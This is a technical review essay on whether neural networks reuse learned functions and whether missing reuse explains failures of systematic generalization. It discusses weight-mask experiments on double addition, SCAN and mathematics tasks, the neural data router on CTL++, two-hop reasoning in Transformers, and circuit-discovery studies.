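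The effect does not always appear, even in simulated evolution. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that alternating targets did not increase modularity under any combination of settings in its model, even when only half of the target changed. *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* (Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues, 2013) found that mutations that add random numbers to connection strengths lead to modularity only in special situations. Gradient descent also changes weights by addition, though not at random. In *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, sparseness mainly amplifies the modularity that other mechanisms produce.

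The link from regularization to modularity is fairly well supported if modularity means specialization. Shi and colleagues show it for L1, and dropout made Csordás and colleagues' image classifiers depend more on class-specific weights. In *Clustering units in neural networks*, which groups units by their behaviour, dropout increased modularity dramatically and other regularization had more modest effects. But the post treats L1 and L2 as much the same, while Shi and colleagues found L2 far less effective. Some penalties also affect a different kind of modularity. *Growing Brains* (2023) describes recurrent networks with a penalty on connection length, in which units with similar functions ended up close together. Their closeness doesn't show whether a function exists once or twice in the network.

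If dropout works by making parts of a network redundant, it encourages several copies of the same function rather than reuse of one copy. Csordás and colleagues also expect dropout to favour redundant sets of weights. A network trained with dropout could therefore be more specialized and reuse less, yet still do better on new data.

The link from modularity to generalization is weaker. Regularization could improve generalization directly and increase modularity as a side effect, which would produce the same correlation. In the comments, the post's author suggests an influence in the other direction, arguing that varying goals select for generalization and thereby for modularity. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note that modular networks outperform others on tasks from answering questions about images to robotics, but that a theoretical explanation has been hard to find.

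Generalization also covers several abilities. L1, L2 and dropout usually help networks handle new examples of the same kind as the training data. The evolved networks adapted quickly to new goals, but they did so over further generations of evolution. None of this evidence tests systematic generalization, which allows no further training.

Forcing several functions into one sparse network does not by itself make them more accurate, and it may make them less accurate. In a short side experiment, Shi and colleagues compared one penalized network for all five rules with five separate networks, which cannot share anything. The single network got 76% of the binary digits right on average, and the separate ones got 87%. However, the separate networks had five times as many weights in total, so the comparison is not a fair test of sharing.

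It is still unknown whether a sparsity penalty can produce reuse, but a simple experiment could test it. A double-addition network that receives one pair at a time could do without nearly half of its hidden weights by sharing an adder. Training it with an L1 penalty would show whether that reduction is enough to make it learn to route both pairs through one adder, or if it would just learn two smaller adders.

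## Why separate copies form: routing and incompatible representations

Routing two pairs of numbers through one adder may be harder for a network than learning a second adder. Csordás and colleagues had expected routing to be easy, but after the networks learned two adders, the researchers proposed that difficult routing might be the reason.

### Moving data without changing it

A computer program can pass a number to a function by copying it. An ordinary feedforward network has only its weights, which multiply and add whatever passes through them, so the same weights have to both carry data to the right place and compute with it. To carry the activities of ten units to ten other units unchanged, the ten weights that connect each unit to its counterpart must be 1, and the other 90 weights between the two groups must be 0. Training starts from random weights, and gradient descent does not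 push them toward this pattern over any other that lowers the error equally well.

One adder can handle both pairs if a 7 from c causes the same activity in it as a 7 from a, even if the two encodings differ. Such encodings are compatible representations, meaning that a later function can use the value whichever route it took. In double addition, the two pairs enter through separate sets of randomly initialized weights. Examples of a + b adjust one set, examples of c + d adjust the other, and making the two sets agree does not lower the loss.

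An argument in the thesis of Csordás shows how much a mismatch can matter. Under plain gradient descent, each training step adds to a layer's weight matrix W the product of a scaled error signal e and the input x that the layer received. After training,

W = W₀ + e₁x₁ᵀ + e₂x₂ᵀ + …

where W₀ holds the initial random weights. The layer's response to a new input x is then

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁ · x) + e₂(x₂ · x) + …

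If x is at right angles to every training input, all the products in brackets are zero, and the layer responds as if it had never been trained. For example, a layer trained only on inputs of the form (p, q, 0, 0) has learned nothing about (0, 0, p, q). Csordás applies this to recurrent networks that must store more variables than they did in training, but it also applies to an adder trained on a and b that then receives c and d in a different encoding.

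The 2020 experiments support only part of this explanation. The networks mostly didn't share weights, and in the control with copied input and output weights, the masks overlapped once both pairs arrived in the same form. But Csordás and colleagues did not measure how hard the routing is to learn, or compare how an unedited network encodes a and c. They describe the necessary weight structure as "hard to learn", but the results would have been the same if training did not require the network to learn it.

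### A network that can copy

Dietz and Klakow (2024), in *Block-Operations*, tested the hypothesis by making routing easier. Their network divides each layer's activity into equal-sized blocks. One component computes weighted averages of the incoming blocks, with weights chosen separately for each input. It can copy a block to a new place by giving that block all the weight. A second component then keeps each block unchanged, replaces it with a newly computed one, or blends the two. Dietz and Klakow expected parts of a network that can easily exchange data to settle on a common format.

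In this version of double addition, each number has one digit, and the network returns the last digit of whichever pair's sum it has to compute. During training, the first pair takes all possible values, but in the second pair one number is always between 0 and 4 and the other between 5 and 9. A network that uses one adder for both pairs should still add the missing combinations correctly, because it was trained on them in the first pair.

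Ordinary feedforward networks of every size got 0% of the missing combinations right, although guessing would get 10%. They had learned to rule out the correct answers. When the low number is 2, for example, the training sums end in 7, 8, 9, 0 or 1. If the other number is also low, the sum ends in a digit from 2 to 6, which was never the correct answer for that 2 in training.

The block networks averaged 20.5%, and 25 of 240 runs got every answer right. Among the shallow, wide versions that worked best, 9 of 12 did. So easier routing made reuse possible on a task where ordinary networks never managed it, though most runs still failed. Dietz and Klakow infer this reuse from accuracy and do not look for a shared adder in the weights. Averaging over blocks also suits addition, because the order of the numbers doesn't matter, and a version that had to pick single blocks did worse.

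The input format also helped these networks, because each number arrived in its own block and in the same format as the others. In a different task, where the network had to update a set of variables, Dietz and Klakow scrambled the units across blocks. Only one of 30 runs then generalized perfectly.

Another experiment by Dietz and Klakow shows how long a network can take to find a route. They cut MNIST images into four parts, rearranged the parts in eight ways, and left some digits out of the training data for some arrangements. After 25,000 steps, the block networks classified 94.5% of test images correctly, compared with 97.5% for a Transformer. After 250,000 steps, the block networks had reached 98.5% and the Transformer 97.7%. The successful block networks put the parts back in a common order in their first layer. When Dietz and Klakow nudged the block networks toward the right order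 for only the first 300 steps, the networks reached 98.4% by step 25,000, so most of the extra training had apparently gone into finding the route.

### What attention can move

Attention could in principle let a Transformer reuse one multiplier, since it moves data between positions and each layer applies the same weights at every position. For a × b + c × d, attention could bring a and b together at one position and c and d at another, and a single multiplier in the next part of the layer could then compute both products at once.

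This is not enough for a × b × c, because the second multiplication has to happen in a later layer, which has its own weights. A Universal Transformer removes this obstacle by using the same weights for all its layers, but Csordás and colleagues argue that another remains. Attention only delivers data to the input of one large block of computation, and adders and multipliers have to form inside that block, where attention can't redirect anything. Attention can select which position's list of numbers to read, but it can't rearrange the numbers within the list. If a multiplier reads its operand from the first ten numbers and the operand is in the last ten, selecting the right list doesn't help.

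The block could also learn to compute several functions in one step, such as a × b × c, and would then contain no separate multiplier to reuse. In his thesis, Csordás gives the example of adding four numbers, which a network can do in one step with a four-way adder or in three steps with a two-way adder. Only the two-way adder is likely to work for five numbers, but networks without a flexible number of steps tend to learn the four-way adder because it can always be used in a single step.

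If every value had its own position, attention could move values freely, but it is unclear what should count as one value. For example, to sort pairs of numbers by their first element, a network has to read that element by itself and then move the whole pair.

### Modules that engineers build in

An alternative is to build the modules by hand and train the network to use them. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that such networks have generalized better than ordinary ones, but doubt that they solve the problem.

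Csordás and colleagues' main example is the routing network, which applies ready-made blocks one after another. Each block passes the next a single fixed-length list of numbers. For double addition, this list has to hold a, b, c and d, either in separate places or mixed together. An addition block has to locate its operands as well as add them, so a block that adds a and b cannot also add c and d, and the network again needs two copies of addition. Other designs run several modules in parallel and let each one select its data by attention, but these have the limits of attention. Csordás and colleagues would therefore prefer ordinary networks to have a general tendency toward specialized functions.

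Later work gives some support to both sides. *What makes Models Compositional?* (2024) describes a finding by Jarvis and colleagues that modular systems can generalize systematically where general-purpose ones do not, but only if their modules separate the parts of the task.

In *Exploring Synchrony for Communication in Modular Neural Networks* (2026), the modules of a network called SyncNet communicate only through one channel, and the phase of an internal rhythm determines which modules exchange data. SyncNet was the most accurate of the models compared on new combinations when training had covered the fewest combinations. A version that addressed data by content learned an equally good solution, and a stable division into modules mattered more than the method of addressing. Hand-built modules can evidently help, but accuracy collapsed when the modules swapped input regions. They were therefore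 not interchangeable, and the paper leaves open whether another task could reuse them.

### The neural data router

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Neural Data Router*, changed the Transformer to move data more easily. Their model uses the same weights in every layer because a network that combines operations in any order needs all of them at every step. The model also needs at least as many layers as the longest chain of dependent operations.

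Some data have to wait while the network works on others, so the model has a copy gate:

new state = g × u + (1 − g) × h

Here h is the current state at one position, u is the replacement the layer computes, and g is a number between 0 and 1. If g is 0, the state passes to the next layer unchanged. The gate's bias starts at −3, which gives a g of about 0.05, so the network initially copies states almost unchanged and has to learn when to replace them.

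The other addition, geometric attention, favours the nearest match. Suppose two positions each match with probability 0.9. The nearer one gets an attention score of 0.9, and the farther one gets 0.9 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.09.

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber tested the model on compositional table lookup (CTL), in which the network has to apply a chain of functions to one of eight symbols. Each function is a random table that turns every symbol into a different one of the eight. They trained on chains of up to five functions and tested on chains of nine or ten. A Transformer with shared layers, but without geometric attention or the copy gate, got 12% or 13% right, depending on the order in which it received the functions. Guessing would get 12.5%. Adding geometric attention raised accuracy to 15% or 16%, and adding the copy gate as well raised it to 100%.

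This supports the routing hypothesis, because shared weights helped little until the network could also leave data unchanged. A bidirectional LSTM, which reads the input in both directions, also solved the task. But on nested sums and products, it got only 82% of the deeper test expressions right, compared with 98% for the neural data router.

### Known functions in new combinations

Longer chains test whether a network can keep applying functions, but they need not contain any new pairing of functions. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) kept the lookup tables and restricted which functions could follow each other in training. It uses 32 functions, chains of up to six functions, and 300,000 training examples.

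The input "d a b 3" stands for d(a(b(3))), so the network has to apply b first. Suppose b turns 3 into 6, a turns 6 into 1, and d turns 1 into 4. The correct output is 4, and the training data do not include the intermediate values 6 and 1.

Two variants of the task divide the functions into two groups. In variant R ("repeating"), the functions in each training example come from the same group, while in test examples the groups alternate. Variant A ("alternating") does the reverse. In both variants, the training data includes every single function applied to every symbol.

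Suppose `a` and `d` belong to the first group and `b` to the second. In variant R, the network can train on `d a 6` and on `b 3`, but `a b 3` occurs only in the test. To answer it, the network must pass `b`'s output, 6, to `a`. During training, `a` received a 6 only directly from the input or from functions in its own group.

The table gives the average accuracy in percent. The first column of results is for new examples that follow the training pattern.

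| Model | Training pattern | Variant A, new pattern | Variant R, new pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Transformer with shared layers | 100 | 21 | 75 |
| Neural data router | 100 | 34 | 75 |

Accuracy on variant R varied widely between runs, which the averages don't show. Eight of the 25 neural data routers and five of the 25 Transformers exceeded 95% accuracy. No run of either model exceeded 95% on variant A. Runs of the same model differed only in their random seeds, so whether a network generalized on variant R depended partly on chance.

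The neural data router's failure is informative because the same design had handled longer chains perfectly. The design can hold data back, apply functions in order and pass on their results. Csordás and colleagues had also expected the single-function examples to give all functions a common encoding, since the functions all read symbols from the same input encoding and send their answers through the same output layer.

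### One symbol, two encodings

To find out what went wrong, Csordás and colleagues compared how a network encodes the same symbol across functions. Each function produces a 6 from exactly one input symbol, so they could make all 32 functions produce a 6 and record the activity just before the output layer each time. They calculated the cosine similarity of each pair of recordings, which is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

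In a neural data router that failed on variant R, the encodings of the symbol 6 formed two clusters, one for each group of functions. In the runs that succeeded, no symbol had separate clusters.

A simplified case shows why single-function training doesn't prevent this. Suppose functions in the first group encode 6 as (5, 3) and those in the second encode it as (5, −3). The output layer can recognize both from the first number alone, so the network gets all the examples with only one function right. But if a function in the first group also learned to rely on the second number, it may treat (5, −3) as something other than 6.

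In the same failed run, encodings of the symbol 3 formed two clusters. One contained encodings from both groups of functions, and a smaller one contained encodings only from the first group. Csordás and colleagues found that encodings from the smaller cluster worked almost exclusively when the next function was also from the first group, while those from the mixed cluster worked with either group. The clusters thus predicted which combinations failed, which is good evidence that incompatible encodings caused the errors.

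All three models reuse the same weights across depth, so weight sharing alone cannot explain why some runs succeeded and others failed. Composition can still fail if a function receives data in an encoding it cannot process. The shared layer could even contain two versions of one lookup table, each for a different encoding of the symbols. Csordás and colleagues did not train weight masks on these networks, so their experiment can't rule this out.

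### How much overlap training needs

Variant S (for "staged") measures how much shared experience the network needs to develop compatible encodings. It has two paths, each with its own first-stage and second-stage functions. In training, a first-stage function leads only to second-stage functions on its own path or in a group that both paths share. In the test, first-stage functions on one path lead to second-stage functions on the other.

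Without the shared group, a network could use different encodings on the two paths and still get every training example right. Csordás and colleagues varied the number of functions in this group and the number of symbols each received from both paths. For full accuracy, the neural data router needed the shared group to contain 16 of the 32 functions, and each of those had to receive six of the eight symbols from both paths.

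That is a lot of overlap for a task with eight symbols, and Csordás and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect as much in language, where functions are more complex and can take several inputs. The other models showed a similar pattern. With 16 shared functions, the Transformer did better than the neural data router, and the bidirectional LSTM did much worse. The LSTM had nearly solved variants A and R, but this result shows that it had not learned a general solution.

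### Facts at the wrong depth

Transformers have similar difficulty combining facts. For example, if Anna's mother is Berta and Berta lives in Bern, then Anna's mother lives in Bern. To make this kind of inference, called two-hop reasoning, the model has to find the intermediate entity, Berta, without writing it down.

Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, trained eight-layer Transformers on artificial facts of this form. For facts that also occurred in two-hop training questions, the researchers could decode the intermediate entity from the fifth layer in 92% of cases before the models could answer new two-hop questions. The models began to answer correctly only as different facts leading to the same entity came to produce similar encodings of it. A value may therefore be decodable before the rest of the network can use it. Ye and colleagues regard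 similar encodings as necessary but not sufficient, because the model also has to learn the second step.

*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports a similar sequence, in which the encoding of "Anna's mother" moves toward the encoding of "Berta" before accuracy improves. Smaller initial weights or stronger weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, substantially restored accuracy on more complex data.

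Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, tested the encodings more directly. They replaced the encoding of Berta reached through "Anna's mother" with one reached through another fact, such as "Carl's teacher", and checked whether the model still answered correctly. It seldom did early in training, but the success rate later rose along with accuracy on new questions.

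Even with compatible encodings of Berta, if the second fact had appeared only by itself in training, the model could answer where Berta lives but not where Anna's mother lives. According to Zhang and colleagues, the lower layers find the answer to a single-fact question, and the upper layers only convert it into output. A two-hop question requires the second lookup to happen in the upper layers, which have never learned that fact. The same problem arises with a × b × c, where the network needs an operation at a depth where it isn't available.

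Consistent with this explanation, training the upper layers further on single facts in the model's internal encoding substantially improved accuracy. Using the same weights for the lower and upper halves of the model also restored most of the missing generalization. The cosine similarity between the intermediate entity's encoding and the form in which the lower layers process an entity rose from about zero to 0.81.

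## The argument from missing reuse to failed generalization

A network that learns addition twice uses extra weights and training examples, but both copies can still add. Csordás and colleagues make the stronger claim that systematic generalization requires reuse. In their conference slides, they attribute the failures on two datasets, SCAN and the Mathematics Dataset, to "a non-universal, pattern recognition-like solution". Their evidence comes from masks trained on one part of a task and tested on the rest.

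### SCAN and its splits

In SCAN, a network translates a command such as "jump twice" into actions, here JUMP JUMP. The language has 13 words and 6 actions. "Left" and "right" put a turn before the action, so "jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP. "Opposite" puts two turns before the action, and "around" produces a turn followed by the action, four times over. "And" and "after" join two commands. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The grammar allows 20,910 commands.

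Lake and Baroni split these commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table shows the best average accuracy among the 180 recurrent designs they tried.

| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A random 80% | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Length | The 16,990 that need at most 22 actions | The 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 20.8 |
| Turn left | "Turn left" alone, and every command without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.3 |
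| Jump | "Jump" alone, and every command without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 1.2 |

In the last two splits, Lake and Baroni repeated the isolated command until it made up about a tenth of training, so the networks saw it often enough. The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ so much because, in training, the action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only in the answer to "jump".

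High accuracy on "turn left" does not mean the network learned the rules. In the run that Lake and Baroni examined, all 45 errors were on commands that joined plain "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. For example, the network was correct on "jump right and turn left twice" but wrong on "jump right and turn left". *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to their study, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization.

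### Two diagnoses

Csordás and colleagues give two possible explanations for a failure on "jump twice". One is that the network may have learned the right procedure for repeating an action, but not that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". The procedure would then work on any word the network encodes as an action, but its encoding of "jump" would be too unusual. Training would not correct this, because it only requires the network to output JUMP when given "jump" alone.

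Alternatively, the network may never have learned a reusable procedure and may instead recognize many separate patterns, each indicating that a certain action comes next. New combinations form new patterns and so need new weights. Csordás and colleagues argue that the network has failed to exploit the compositional structure of the task only in this second case.

Some evidence supports the first explanation. Lake and Baroni compared a network's encodings of different commands and found that the nearest neighbour of "run" was "look", with a cosine similarity of 0.73, while the nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, accept that the "jump" split may test how quickly a network learns a new word more than whether it can combine words.

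They therefore tested combinations of words that appeared in many training commands. When training left out only "jump around right" but included "around right" with other verbs, the network got 98.43% of the test commands right. When training left out "around right" with every verb, accuracy fell to 2.46%, although training still included many commands with "around left" and with "right". The network failed to work out the phrase "around right" from its two words, even though it could use the phrase with another verb once training had included it.

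Loula and colleagues then added commands with "look around right" a few at a time. Accuracy on "jump around right" reached 70% with 64 extra commands and peaked with 512. They interpret this slow rise as a sign that the network accumulates evidence about specific cases. One network correctly translated "jump right after walk around right" but turned the wrong way once in "walk around right" alone.

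These results favour the second explanation without using masks, though one could still object that the network had failed to link "right" with "left". *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes failures on SCAN to memorized biases that are present in the training set. In the training data for the "jump" split, for example, JUMP never follows another action, so a network can learn never to put it there without contradicting any training example.

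### Masking a network that has seen everything

Csordás and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that the networks failed only because they lacked evidence about "jump". They first trained each network on the simple split, which contains all kinds of commands, including "jump twice". Then they froze the weights and trained a mask on the training set of one of the harder splits. For the "jump" split, this training set contained "jump" only by itself. They tested the masked network on the combinations that the training set left out. For comparison, they also tested masks trained on the full range of commands.

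They used the two-layer LSTM that had performed best overall in Lake and Baroni's experiments, with shorter word vectors, and a Transformer with three layers for reading the command and three for producing the actions. They trained each network for 25,000 steps, and each mask for the same number. They did not mask the word vectors, so the network kept the vector it had learned for "jump".

Both networks did far worse on the left-out combinations with a mask trained on the restricted set than with one trained on all commands. The restricted masks had evidently removed weights that the networks needed for those combinations. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks need some weights only for certain combinations of inputs, even though the same rules govern all combinations.

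The clearest loss of weights in the LSTM was in the output layer. The mask for the "jump" split removed nearly 100 of the 200 weights between the last hidden layer and I_JUMP, the dataset's symbol for the action JUMP. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to detect various situations that call for a jump, and that the output layer combined these detections. They expect a general solution to treat the action as a variable, so that the network can repeat or move any action in the same way.

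The masked networks still did better on the left-out combinations than networks trained only on the restricted set. Csordás and colleagues call this advantage marginal at one point and significant at another, but whatever its size, it shows that the masked networks kept some of what they had learned from the full range of commands. What they kept could be a better encoding of "jump", which the mask could not alter, or part of a procedure for combining words.

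### From easy questions to hard ones

The second dataset consists of mathematics questions at about high-school level, written as text. Csordás and colleagues chose five of its 56 tasks: adding or subtracting, solving linear equations, differentiating, sorting, and collecting the terms of a polynomial. In the last task, the network must turn "-26*v - 67 + 29*v + 12*v - 3 - 155" into "15*v - 225".

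The dataset has easy, medium and hard questions for each task. For each task, the researchers trained five Transformers on all three levels, trained a mask for each network on the easy questions, and tested the masked networks on the hard ones. In all five tasks, accuracy was lower than with masks trained on all levels. The hard questions therefore depended on weights that the easy ones did not need, even though the same rules of arithmetic and algebra apply to both.

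The size of the drop is hard to interpret because the hard sets can include questions from the easier levels. Suppose a fifth of the questions in a hard set are easy, and a masked network answers all of these correctly and scores 60% on the whole set. It then answers only half of the hard questions correctly. The overlap makes the drop look smaller than it is, so it cannot be the cause of the drop.

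### The argument in steps

The case that missing reuse explains the failures on new combinations rests on six steps:

1. Systematic generalization requires the same weights to apply a rule in every combination that the rule governs.
2. A network trained on all kinds of commands has the weights to solve the left-out combinations, so it does not lack evidence about them.
3. The restricted training set illustrates every rule, so a mask trained on it keeps all the weights that a rule-based solution needs.
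4. With this mask, the network fails on many of the left-out combinations.
5. The network therefore relied on combination-specific weights and not on general rules.
6. Networks trained only on the restricted set fail for the same reason.

The second step is sound. Lake and Baroni's networks reached almost 100% accuracy on the simple split, and the masks did not change the word vectors. Csordás and colleagues conclude from this only that a missing link between words cannot be the sole problem, and they leave open that it contributes.

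The fourth step is an observation, and it held for two kinds of network on SCAN and on five mathematical tasks. The argument depends most on the third step, because without it the network's failure after masking is weak evidence of whether it had been following rules.

### Weights that "jump" alone does not exercise

A network can process a training set's examples of a rule without using every weight that implements the rule. The examples below, which are analysis rather than experimental results, show how a mask could break a network that follows rules perfectly.

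Suppose a network stores the current action in four units, one each for walking, running, looking and jumping. At every step, it copies each unit's activity forward through a weight of 1, so that it can produce the action again later. "Twice" works the same way for all four actions. The network produces the stored action, keeps it, and produces it again. This rule is fully general, even though each action has its own copying weight.

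In the "jump" split, "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice" require three of these weights. The command "jump" calls for its action only once, so the fourth weight makes no difference. The sparsity penalty removes it, and the masked network fails on "jump twice". This failure would look like evidence for combination-specific weights, even though the network had used the same procedure for all four actions.

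A weaker penalty would not solve the problem. If no example needs the copying weight, nothing counteracts the penalty as it lowers the weight's logit. Adam, the optimizer in these experiments, also rescales the steps for each logit, so a small, steady gradient moves it nearly as fast as a large one. With the learning rate of 0.01 that Csordás and colleagues used, a logit that starts at 2.197 and is affected only by the penalty would fall below zero after roughly 220 of the 25,000 steps. Masks trained on all commands would keep the weight despite the same penalty because their examples include "jump twice".

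The lost output weights for I_JUMP could have a similar cause. Suppose four hidden units are active whenever the next action is a jump, each adds 1 to the score for I_JUMP, and the network chooses the action with the highest score. When the command is just "jump", the next-best action scores 1, so two of the four weights are enough. After a left turn, some activity from the turn remains and LTURN scores 3. The full network still chooses I_JUMP by 4 to 3, but with a mask that kept only two of the weights, I_JUMP scores 2 and the network turns again. The removed weights raise the score for I_JUMP in both situations, but the network needs them only after the turn.

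Csordás and colleagues' explanation, that the network has different detectors for different situations, predicts the same loss of weights. Recording the hidden units that feed the removed weights while the network answers "jump" alone could help decide between the two explanations. If the units are active, they signal a jump there too, and the mask has removed strength the network didn't need. If they are inactive, they are likely to be detectors for other situations.

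The mathematics experiment has the same weakness. If the easy additions use shorter numbers than the hard ones, training a mask on the easy additions gives no incentive to keep the weights that handle the extra digits. Even an ordinary electronic adder has separate wiring for each digit, and cutting the wires for the highest digit causes errors only with large numbers.

So the experiments support the conclusion that commands like "jump twice" need weights that neither "jump" alone nor "walk twice" needs, but they do not establish the stronger claim that the networks lacked rules. The need for separate weights can explain part of why a network trained only on the restricted set fails, since nothing in that set would train those weights. In the example with four units, the weight that copies the jump would keep its random starting value. The remedy would then be to encode "jump" and "walk"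 so that they use the same connections, which is again a problem of compatible representations.

### A control with known rules

The third step needs a control network that researchers know follows rules. They could write a program that translates SCAN commands, convert it into the weights of a network, train a mask on the "jump" split and test the masked network on "jump twice". If this network also failed after masking, researchers could not use the method to distinguish a rule-based solution from a collection of patterns. If it passed, the failures of the trained networks would be much stronger evidence that those networks don't follow rules.

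The result might depend on how the program encodes actions. A version with a separate unit for each action, like the one above, would almost certainly fail. A version with the same units for all actions might pass, because "walk twice" and "run twice" would preserve the weights that "jump twice" depends on. Running both would show whether the mask test detects missing rules or only separate encodings.

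Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) carried out part of such a control in *Circuit Compositions*. They used Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into Transformer weights, to build networks for four operations on strings: copying, reversing, swapping the first and last symbols, and repeating the last one. Their masks, which select units rather than individual weights, recovered every unit of the compiled programs and reproduced the programs' behaviour perfectly. But they trained each mask on examples of the whole operation, whereas the SCAN argument depends on what happens when a mask is trained on only some of the cases to which a rule applies.

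Csordás and colleagues' control on double addition, in which they copied weights to force sharing, has the same gap. It shows that masks can detect a shared adder when both sums cover all numbers from 0 to 99. If the mask for one sum had been trained only on numbers below 50, the inputs for the tens digits 5 to 9 would always have been zero. The mask would have removed their connections, and the sum would have been wrong for larger numbers even with a perfect adder in the hidden layers.

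### The search for "repeat"

Lepori and colleagues raise a different objection, which is that the SCAN masks select the weights for a set of commands, but Csordás and colleagues never looked for a subnetwork that performs a single operation, such as a general "repeat" that turns "jump twice" into JUMP JUMP. A network could contain such a subnetwork and still fail on "jump twice" because "jump" does not reach the subnetwork in the right form. Lepori and colleagues found subnetworks for parts of a task in some of their odd-one-out networks.

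To look for "repeat" in SCAN, one could train one mask on "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", and another on the same verbs alone. Weights that appear only in the first mask would be candidates for the operation. If removing them from the full network broke "jump twice" but not "jump", the network would be using the same "repeat" for a verb that was not used in the search. This test avoids the problem with unused weights because it removes weights that the mask kept and doesn't require the mask to have kept everything.

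Mondorf and colleagues have since looked for subnetworks of this kind in a Transformer with about 58 million parameters. They trained it on ten string operations from a dataset by Hupkes and colleagues, and learned a mask over its units for each operation. The operations included "copy", which returns A B C unchanged, and "repeat", which turns A B C into A B C A B C. They set each removed unit to its average activity instead of zero.

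The circuit for "repeat" also copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the circuit for "copy" could not repeat them, even though repeating a string only requires copying it twice. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others, which is consistent with a network that uses its copying circuit as part of repeating. However, chance alone would produce some overlap. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, so about 39% of a random selection of units would also lie inside it. When the circuits that reverse, swap and shift symbols were compared in pairs, about 60% of the smaller circuit lay inside the larger (a measure called IoMin), which suggests some real sharing. Yet these circuits were worse at each other's operations than several pairs with less overlap.

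Mondorf and colleagues also merged pairs of circuits by keeping every unit in either one. Neither the "repeat" circuit nor the "reverse" circuit could perform "echo", which turns A B C into A B C C, but their union did so with 78% accuracy. The union also lost some of the original circuits' abilities. Mondorf and colleagues take the result as a sign of some modularity, but the union might also perform "echo" because it is larger and therefore closer to the full network, which can perform all ten operations.

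*CircuitTree* (2026) goes much further and merges 39 separately found circuits. The merged circuit transcribes English syllables made of a consonant and a vowel, although neither the search for the circuits nor the merging was optimized for that task. This is good evidence that separately found circuits can work together, but an algorithm outside the network combined them, so it remains open whether a network does the same by itself when given a new combination. Mondorf and colleagues' circuits are closer to the "repeat" that Lepori and colleagues had in mind, but their masks were trained on every kind of string used to test them, so they do not show whether "repeat" works on a symbol that the network learned only in isolation.

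### Is reuse necessary?

The first step of the argument is too strong if it means that a network must never have two copies of a function. Two copies can both handle new inputs if each has learned the whole rule, as with the two multipliers described earlier. In his thesis, Csordás states the requirement less strongly than the original paper does, writing that reuse "should hold" if a network is to combine modules in new ways.

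SCAN is different because the training set of the "jump" split contains no example of a repeated jump. If the network had separate weights for repeating each action, those for jumping would get no training and could work only by luck. To handle "jump twice" reliably, the network must therefore use something it learned from "walk twice" or "run twice". Reuse is necessary in this narrower sense. When a rule has to work on a case with no training examples, the weights that apply it must have learned it from other cases. The network may still have some separate weights for "jump", as long as the command "jump" alone is enough to train them.

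### Is it sufficient?

Lepori and colleagues give an example of a system that is compositional by design but still makes mistakes. It represents colour and shape separately and combines them, but it assigns a much higher prior probability to red objects than to blue ones. As a result, it may answer "red circle" when shown a blue circle.

Suppose the system expects 99 red objects for every blue one, and that what it sees is ten times as likely if the object is blue. The odds are then 99 to 10 in favour of red, or about 91%, so it answers "red" even though the picture itself points to blue. It uses the same representation of "circle" for every colour and the same rule for combining colour with shape. A test of its answers would suggest that it cannot combine colours with shapes, when it has only misjudged the colour. For this reason, Lepori and colleagues study structure directly and leave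 its relationship to generalization for future work.

Shared weights can also fail for reasons unrelated to expectations. An LSTM reads every word of a SCAN command with the same weights, but this reuse did not help it with "jump twice". In the CTL++ experiments, some networks with the same weights in every layer failed because different functions encoded the same symbol differently. *Systematic Generalization*, a study of language understanding, found that models with hand-built modules generalized much more systematically than others but were highly sensitive to how the modules were connected. When the models had to learn these connections, they often learned unsuitable ones. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* adds that even when an architecture guarantees that modules are combined, each module may not learn a useful part of the task.

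### Did its absence cause the failures?

Even if reuse is necessary in the narrower sense, its absence may not have caused the failures that Lake and Baroni observed. The sixth step applies findings from one set of networks to another. Csordás and colleagues masked networks that had trained on all kinds of commands and could handle "jump twice" before masking. The networks that failed had trained only on the restricted set, and the masks from the first group don't show what the second group had learned.

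The two groups also differ in how well they encode "jump". A network trained on the "jump" split encodes it poorly, as Lake and Baroni's similarity scores show, while the masked networks kept a good encoding. The failures on "jump" may therefore have two causes, and the masks provide evidence about only one. Lake and Baroni found that adding 8 different commands that combined "jump" with other words to the training set raised accuracy on the remaining ones to 38.3%, and that adding 32 raised it to 88.4%. These examples could have improved the encoding of "jump", trained weights specific to its combinations, or both.

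Much of the error on the length split comes from ending the output at the wrong point. When Lake and Baroni prevented their best network for this split from stopping before it had produced the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (2021) describes the same problem in a task that requires repeating the input. Transformers repeated the input with little trouble but did not learn when to stop.

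Csordás traces this problem in Transformers largely to how they represent position. Transformers usually number each position from the start of the sequence, so a network trained on short answers is never trained on the higher numbers. Relative position encoding uses the distance between two positions instead. When Csordás trained an ordinary Transformer on SCAN commands with up to 27 actions, switching to relative encoding alone raised its median accuracy on commands with more actions from 30% to 100%. The layers still had separate weights, so weight sharing did not cause the improvement. With the original limit of 22 actions, accuracy rose only from 0% to 20%. Most of the test commands for that limit also contain combinations absent from training, and Csordás notes that the network still has difficulty with those.

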